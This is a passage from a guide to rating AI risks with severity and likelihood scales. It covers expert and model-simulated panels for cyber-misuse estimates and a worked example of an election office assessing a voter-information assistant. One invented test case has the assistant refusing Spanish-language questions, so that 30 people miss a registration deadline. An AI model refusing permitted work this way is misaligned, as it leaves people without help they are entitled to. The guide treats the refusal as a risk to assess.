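The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles showed. One thought a model that could solve them would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought real attacks were too messy for puzzle-solving to make much difference. More puzzles would not resolve this, but a controlled trial in which people attempt realistic tasks might.

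The experts also wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. The researchers excluded the answers of two of the seven experts, who had misunderstood the question. A panel needs the same details as any other rater, including the exposure unit and the period.

A larger study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides the yearly damage into four factors:

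Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Nine security experts estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the amount of damage for one kind of attack. They gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and disagreed far less about the chance of success than about the other three factors. Unlike a probability, which cannot exceed 100%, the number of attacks has no upper limit. The disagreement about attempts is a problem for any likelihood scale that counts harm per year, because the yearly figure depends on the number of attempts. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

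Because expert panels are slow, Lorenz and Fritz replaced them with language models that played different specialists and revised their answers after anonymous feedback. To check the models against known answers, they hid one AI system's result on a security test and asked a panel of models to estimate it in a single round. The two leading models they used were off by about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other systems' results. The ranges the models gave were much less reliable and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

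These known answers were test scores, which are easier to estimate than harm. The artificial panels also agreed with human panels on most questions about actual risks, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because nobody knows whether the humans were right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem and notes that groups of human experts disagree with one another.

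Language models are already useful for testing the questions meant for an expert panel. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasons and traced a disagreement between the models and a human panel to an ambiguous question about ransomware. When they reworded the question, the models gave consistent estimates. A company could find such faults in an afternoon, before it pays anyone to answer the questions.

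### What a panel can set on a scale

Panels are well suited to setting severity levels because comparing different kinds of harm requires value judgements. For example, whether a wrongful arrest belongs in the same level as a broken leg cannot be settled from records. The panel should include people whom the system could harm. If the members still disagree after several rounds, the organisation should choose a level and record the objections.

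A panel can justify a range of likelihood levels but rarely a single one, so the form should show every level the estimates cover. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, "unknown" is the better entry, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend.

The panel should estimate only the steps for which the company has no data. For the medicines chatbot, the company can use logs to count how often people ask about doses and tests to measure how often the model gives a dangerous one. The panel could then estimate how often a parent would follow the advice and how often a child would be seriously hurt. A reviewer who disagrees with one figure can change it without discarding the others.

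A panel may also raise a rating above what the records suggest, for example because its members know of a new kind of attack. It needs a stronger reason to lower a rating than to raise one. If a test found three dangerous answers in a thousand, experts who still consider the failure rare should have to explain why the test doesn't resemble real use.

It is not the panel's role to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The MIT and Queensland researchers argue that under many risk governance frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. This comparison relies on the percentages more than it should, given their own warning. But the argument for acting on the largest risks does not depend on precise percentages. Even if the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities were ten times too high, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would still be about 2%.

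## A worked example: building the scales and rating one AI risk

In this example, a state election office wants to offer voters an AI assistant that answers questions about how to register and when and where to vote. The office, assistant and experts are invented, but the error rate comes from a real test of seven AI platforms. The risk is that people lose their vote because the assistant gave them a wrong answer.

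### The decision and the event

The office starts with the decision because it determines which differences the levels must capture. In August, its director must choose whether to open the assistant to the public for the November election as it stands, open it with extra safeguards, or hold it back. Each cell of the matrix should therefore correspond to one of these three actions.

Next, the office defines the event:

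*Between the assistant's launch and the close of polls in one statewide election, at least X eligible people who want to vote fail to cast a ballot that counts, because they relied on a wrong answer from the assistant.*

The period is one election, so raters can't disagree about whether they are rating a week or a decade. The words "a ballot that counts" exclude people who recover from a mistake. For example, States United's *AI and Elections* warns that voters may arrive at the wrong polling place, but some of them will still reach the right one in time.

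*X* is the severity threshold, and the office takes the values of *X* from the severity scale. "At least 100 people" and "at least 1,000 people" are different events, so each needs its own likelihood.

The office expects 200,000 questions about voting rules and logistics in this period. It writes that number on the form because twice as many questions would mean roughly twice the harm. It also notes that it is rating the assistant's total harm, not how much more or less harm the assistant causes than the commercial chatbots that many voters would otherwise ask.

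### Severity and likelihood levels

| Severity level | People who lose their vote |
|---|---|
| **1** | 1 to 9 |
| **2** | 10 to 99 |
| **3** | 100 to 999 |
| **4** | 1,000 to 9,999 |
| **5** | 10,000 or more |

The scale counts whole people, so there are no gaps between levels. The top level has no upper limit, but 200,000 questions limit it to a twentyfold range unless users pass wrong answers on to others.

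| Likelihood level | Probability in one election |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| **2** | 0.1% to under 1% |
| **3** | 1% to under 10% |
| **4** | 10% to 100% |

The likelihood scale stops at 0.01%, or once in 10,000 elections. The office lists rarer events outside the matrix, so it should first decide whether it would tolerate losing 10,000 votes at that likelihood.

### An action for every cell

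Both scales rise in tenfold steps, so the office can add the two levels to rank the cells by expected loss. It assigns "Launch" to cells with a sum of 5 or less, "Safeguard" to those with 6 or 7, and "Hold" to those with 8 or 9.

| Likelihood | 1–9 votes | 10–99 votes | 100–999 votes | 1,000–9,999 votes | 10,000+ votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4: 10% to 100%** | Launch | Safeguard | Safeguard | Hold | Hold |
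| **3: 1% to under 10%** | Launch | Launch | Safeguard | Safeguard | Hold |
| **2: 0.1% to under 1%** | Launch | Launch | Launch | Safeguard | Safeguard |
| **1: 0.01% to under 0.1%** | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch | Safeguard |

Every Hold cell represents an expected loss of at least 100 votes, because the smallest cases are a 10% chance of losing 1,000 votes and a 1% chance of losing 10,000. The director can defend or change that threshold before anyone knows which cell the assistant will be placed in.

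Under "Launch," staff still correct every wrong answer they find and try to reach the voter who received it, because voting is a right and the office may not ignore even a few lost votes.

In each column, the rater marks the cell that matches the chance of losing that many votes *or more*, as Taggart and Wilke do for weather warnings. The director takes the strictest action among the marked cells.

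### Testing the scales with two raters

Two employees who did not write the scales now rate the same cases without talking to each other. The office chooses cases whose outcome is known, so that the raters have no reason to disagree about the facts. Here are four invented ones, with the severity level each rater chose:

| Case | Rater A | Rater B | What the office changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant says people can vote by text message. 15 people do so and learn of the mistake after the polls close. | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
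| 120 people go to a polling place that has moved. 70 of them find the new one in time. | 3 | 2 | It prints the definition of the event beside the levels, since only 50 people failed to vote |
| The assistant refuses to answer questions in Spanish, and 30 people miss the registration deadline. | None | 2 | It rates refusals as a separate risk |
| A user posts the assistant's wrong date in a neighbourhood group. 12 people who never used the assistant miss the election. | None | 2 | It counts people who received the answer second-hand |

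The first case has a precedent. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta's Llama 2 told testers that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

The raters also need cases for likelihood. Suppose the office's telephone line gave a wrong date in 2 of the last 40 elections, and at least 100 people missed the vote each time. Both raters should calculate 5% per election, which is level 3. If one of them divides by the number of phone calls, the form doesn't state the exposure unit clearly enough.

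*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, shows another way to run such a test. Eight raters scored the separate factors behind the severity of 25 threats, and the researchers calculated the severity levels from those scores. Pairs of raters ended up at the same level 92.3% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. The procedure is useful because any disagreement must come from a particular factor, not from arithmetic. The election office can likewise ask raters for the number of questions, the share of wrong answers and the share of those that lead to a lost vote, then use a spreadsheet to find the matrix cell.

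### From wrong answers to lost votes

The assistant is new and has no record, so the office borrows one. The non-profit behind Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact. Rounded to 14%, this gives:

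200,000 questions × 14% = 28,000 wrong or outdated answers

No record shows how many of these wrong answers would make someone lose their vote. A voter may notice the mistake, check the official website, or find out in time to put it right. The office therefore asks a panel of experts to estimate the share of wrong answers that lead to a lost vote. Suppose the panel's middle value is 1%, with a 5% chance that the true share is below 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 5%.

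| Share of wrong answers that cost a vote | Lost votes | Severity level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28 | 2 |
| 1% | 280 | 3 |
| 5% | 1,400 | 4 |

The range crosses three severity levels. To find the cells, the rater converts the range into a likelihood for each column. The panel estimates a 50% chance that the loss exceeds 280 votes and a 5% chance that it exceeds 1,400. The chance of losing at least 1,000 votes must therefore lie between 5% and 50%.

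| Lost votes | Chance | Likelihood level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Over 95% | 4 | Launch |
| At least 10 | Over 95% | 4 | Safeguard |
| At least 100 | 50% to 95% | 4 | Safeguard |
| At least 1,000 | 5% to 50% | 3 or 4 | Safeguard or Hold |
| At least 10,000 | Under 0.01% | Outside the matrix | None |

The last row requires one more question to the panel, because the panel's three values establish only that the chance is below 5%. A loss of 10,000 votes would occur only if 36% of the wrong answers each led to a lost vote, which is seven times the panel's high value. Suppose the panel puts the chance of that below 0.01%. That estimate covers only scattered mistakes. If the assistant's database contained one wrong deadline, everyone who asked about it would get the same wrong answer, so the office rates that scenario separately.

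The action depends on whether the chance of losing 1,000 votes is above or below 10%, and the panel's answers aren't enough to determine which. The office takes the higher level, so the rating for now is Hold.

The 14% also includes mistakes that would be very unlikely to stop anyone from voting. The testers judged that only 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. At that rate, there would be 11,800 such answers. If 1% of them each led to a lost vote, 118 votes would be lost, with a range of 12 to 590, and a loss of 1,000 votes would look much less likely.

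But the office can't just swap the numbers. Its panel was thinking of all 28,000 wrong answers, and 1% of those is the same number of votes as 2.4% of the 11,800 misleading ones. The office has to ask the panel again, this time about misleading answers only.

### Which measurement would narrow the range most

Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, describe a "backwards approach" for finding the inputs that matter. The analyst starts from a different conclusion and works out how far each input would have to move to produce it. Here the conclusion is a loss of 1,000 votes, where severity level 4 begins:

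| Input | Value used | Value that gives 1,000 lost votes | Is that value plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200,000 | About 714,000 | No, if the office's forecast is roughly right |
| Wrong answers | 14% | 50% | Unlikely; the worst platform in the test was wrong or outdated one time in three |
| Share that cost a vote | 1% | 3.6% | Yes, it lies within the panel's range |

The office should therefore measure the share of wrong answers that lead to a lost vote. But changing one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. If the assistant were wrong one time in three, a share of only 1.5% would be enough to lose 1,000 votes.

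The office could run a mock election in which 1,000 volunteers receive a wrong answer and researchers record who acts on it without checking, because it can't leave real voters with wrong answers. If ten volunteers would have lost their vote, the estimate is still 1%, but its 95% interval is now about 0.5% to 1.8%. That means roughly 130 to 510 lost votes, all within level 3. Volunteers may check less carefully than people with a real vote to lose, so the trial would probably overestimate the number of lost votes.

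### Grading the strength of knowledge

Two offices could place a risk in the same cell, one based on years of records and the other on a guess. Flage and Aven's grading lets a reader see the difference. Uncertainty is minor only if the evidence meets all four conditions in the second column below, and significant if any one condition in the third column applies. Otherwise, it is moderate.

| Aspect | Minor uncertainty | Significant uncertainty | The voting assistant |
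|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | Well understood, with models of the required accuracy | Poorly understood, or models are missing or predict poorly | No tested model links wrong answers to lost votes |
| **Assumptions** | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications | The assistant is wrong as often as seven general platforms |
| **Data** | Much reliable data | No data, or unreliable data | Useful data on wrong answers, none on lost votes |
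| **Experts** | Broad agreement | No agreement | Suppose the panel broadly agrees on its range |

Three of the four aspects point to significant uncertainty, which later papers call weak knowledge. These gaps extend beyond this office. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) describe a meeting of researchers days before the American midterms and write that fundamental questions remain about the technology's reliability.

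Assessors could interpret the original wording differently. *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) describes a hypothetical case with no data and a poor model, but reasonable assumptions and agreement among experts. One assessor could call the uncertainty significant because two of the conditions apply, while another could call it moderate because the evidence is mixed. Flage and Aven responded in 2017 with a clearer rule, in which the assessor grades each aspect as strong, moderate or weak and takes the weakest grade as the overall grade.

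This rule gives a unique answer but is very strict. Of the 81 possible combinations of grades, 65 are weak overall, 15 are moderate and only one is strong. Goerlandt and Reniers also point out that if an analyst with strong data, assumptions and expert statements adds a crude model as a further check, the overall grade falls from strong to weak, even though the earlier evidence is no worse. They had previously suggested grading the aspects without combining them.

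For an AI rating, it is more useful to grade the knowledge behind each input than to give a single grade of "weak", because the director can then see what to investigate. The office's knowledge is moderate for the number of questions and the share of wrong answers, and weak for the share of wrong answers that led to a lost vote.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that a weak grade describes the knowledge available, and that a careful assessment based on little data can be better than a careless one based on a lot. A weak grade is therefore not a criticism of the assessor. They reviewed evaluations of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to make such omissions harder, but have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

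### What to write beside the rating

The office's record for the first rating could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Event** | People lose their vote in one statewide election after relying on a wrong answer; scattered mistakes only |
| **Rating** | Hold, because the chance of losing at least 1,000 votes may exceed 10% |
| **Estimate** | 280 lost votes, range 28 to 1,400 (severity levels 2 to 4) |
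| **Documented evidence** | 13.9% of answers wrong or outdated; Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 sample |
| **Expert opinion** | 0.1%, 1% and 5% of wrong answers cost a vote; panel's names, date and exact question attached |
| **System version** | The test covered seven public platforms, not this assistant; assistant's own version number attached |
| **Assumptions** | 200,000 questions; same error rate as the seven platforms; no single error reaches everybody |
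| **Strength of knowledge** | Questions: moderate. Wrong answers: moderate. Share that cost a vote: weak |
| **Safeguards counted** | None |
| **Review** | After any test of the assistant, new version or change of data source |
| **Signed** | Assessor and director, with dates |

(The test took place in October, so an office that must decide in August would be preparing for a later election.)

The record should state what counts as an error, because tests define errors differently. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers as errors gives a higher figure than counting only wrong facts.

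Dates and versions matter for the same reason. In the Proof News test, which included the much older Llama 2, a majority of testers rated about half the answers inaccurate. An office that used this result would expect 100,000 wrong answers and, if 1% of those led to a lost vote, 1,000 lost votes. The estimate would rise to severity level 4 even though the office's own assistant had not changed.

A test can go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October ChatGPT had a live feed of voting information that Democracy Works compiles with election officials. An October sample could therefore contain answers from before and after ChatGPT got the feed.

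Assumptions need their own line because the results of a risk assessment are conditional on the background knowledge behind them, as Berner and Flage (2016) explain in *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*. The weakest assumption here is probably that a purpose-built assistant is wrong as often as a general chatbot. The University of Maryland describes a voter assistant that searches stored pages from the election boards of the state and one county, and retrieves the seven most relevant passages for each question. This design may well make fewer mistakes than a general chatbot.

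A record this long needs a short explanation at the top. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency asks for a rationale of no more than 200 words per risk. It also asks the responsible official to give their name, position and the date, and a senior sponsor to state that the analysis supports the recommendation.

### Confirming a low likelihood

The office next rates the scenario it set aside, in which the system gives everyone who asks the same wrong deadline. Suppose the assessor estimates a 0.05% chance that at least 10,000 votes would be lost this way. That puts the risk in cell 1/5, "Safeguard". If the true chance were 2%, the risk would belong in cell 3/5, "Hold", so underestimating the likelihood could lead the office to put a dangerous system into use.

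In the Alan Turing Institute's proposal, Leslie and colleagues require the project team to consult experts and stakeholders when a harm is rated "unlikely" but its total score is still moderate or high, to confirm that the probability really is low. Whether this rule applies here depends on how the team rates the gravity of the harm. Having over 100,000 users adds 1.5 points to the score, and a rating of "unlikely" adds 1. If the team considers the damage temporary, it adds 2 points for gravity, for a total of 4.5, which is low. If it considers the damage enduring, it adds 3 points, for a total of 5.5, which is moderate and triggers the consultation. The "enduring" rating is easier to defend because nobody can vote after the polls have closed.

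The office needs both the Turing rule, which depends on the gravity of the harm, and Flage and Aven's grading, which depends on the quality of the evidence. It could require confirmation whenever a harm at severity level 4 or 5 has a likelihood below 1%. It could also have the assessor show the strength-of-knowledge grades to the people consulted, because without evidence to examine they would only add their opinions to the assessor's. County officials, for instance, might know that courts often change deadlines late in a campaign.

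### Updating the rating when test results arrive

Before the launch, the office tests its own assistant on 1,000 English and Spanish questions from a small pilot. Staff check each answer against the official rules. Suppose 20 answers, or 2%, are wrong or outdated.

The office replaces the 14% with 2% rather than averaging them, because the old figure described other systems. It now expects 4,000 wrong answers. The panel's estimate stays the same.

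| | First rating | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers** | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| **Lost votes, middle value** | 280 (level 3) | 40 (level 2) |
| **Lost votes, range** | 28 to 1,400 | 4 to 200 |
| **Severity levels crossed** | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| **Strength of knowledge: wrong answers** | Moderate | Strong |
| **Strength of knowledge: share that cost a vote** | Weak | Weak |
| **Action** | Hold | Safeguard |

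To lose 1,000 votes now, a quarter of the wrong answers would have to lead to a lost vote, which is five times the panel's high value. The chance of that is below 5%, so that column no longer leads to "Hold". The chance of losing at least 100 votes is between 5% and 50%, which means "Safeguard" at either likelihood level. The test's margin of error doesn't change the result. With 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.1%, but the high estimate would then be 310 lost votes, still below 1,000.

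The test moved the range, but the high value is still 50 times the low one, because all of that spread comes from the panel. The overall grade would also remain "weak" under the weakest-aspect rule, although the office now knows far more. The mock election would narrow the range to about 19 to 73 lost votes, all in level 2.

The director can make the assistant available with safeguards, such as a link to the official page beside every date. The office keeps the first rating in the file so that a later reader can see that it applied the same scales to new evidence.

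### When to use a quantitative model instead

The matrix is enough when every plausible value leads to the same action, as it does after the test, but not when the director has to choose between safeguards. Suppose staff could check all answers about deadlines, which would halve the number of wrong answers, or the assistant could show the official page, which would cut the share of wrong answers that cost someone a vote by 60%. The middle estimate would fall from 40 lost votes to 20 with the staff checks or 16 with the official page. All three figures are in level 2, so the matrix can't show the effect of either safeguard.

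A similar problem arises when risks add up across offices. If fifty election offices used the same assistant and each expected to lose 40 votes, each would record level 2, but their combined expected loss would be 2,000 votes, which is level 4. The location of the lost votes can also matter, since forty votes spread over a state will rarely change a result, but forty in a district with a margin of 25 could.

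In all these cases, the office should keep the numbers and calculate with them:

Lost votes = questions × share of wrong answers × share that cost a vote

A Monte Carlo simulation suits this formula, but a hand calculation can also approximate the average loss. A standard approximation gives the low and high values a weight of 0.185 each and the middle value 0.63. The average loss is then 0.185 × 4 + 0.63 × 40 + 0.185 × 200, or about 63 votes. The range stretches much further above 40 than below it, so the average is more than 50% higher than the middle estimate, a difference that the matrix does not show.

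A model like this can't calculate an AI system's failure rate from the reliability of its parts, as engineers do for a power plant. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that neural networks don't break down into components with known failure rates, and recommend estimates in broad bands instead of precise probabilities. The office should therefore enter ranges into the model and report the result as a range.

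Flage and Aven add that analysts should not present a calculated risk as the final answer, since other assumptions, data or models would have produced a different result. For the voting assistant, the share of wrong answers that lead to a lost vote would still be the panel's guess. If the director has money for only one more piece of work, she would learn more from the mock election than from the simulation.
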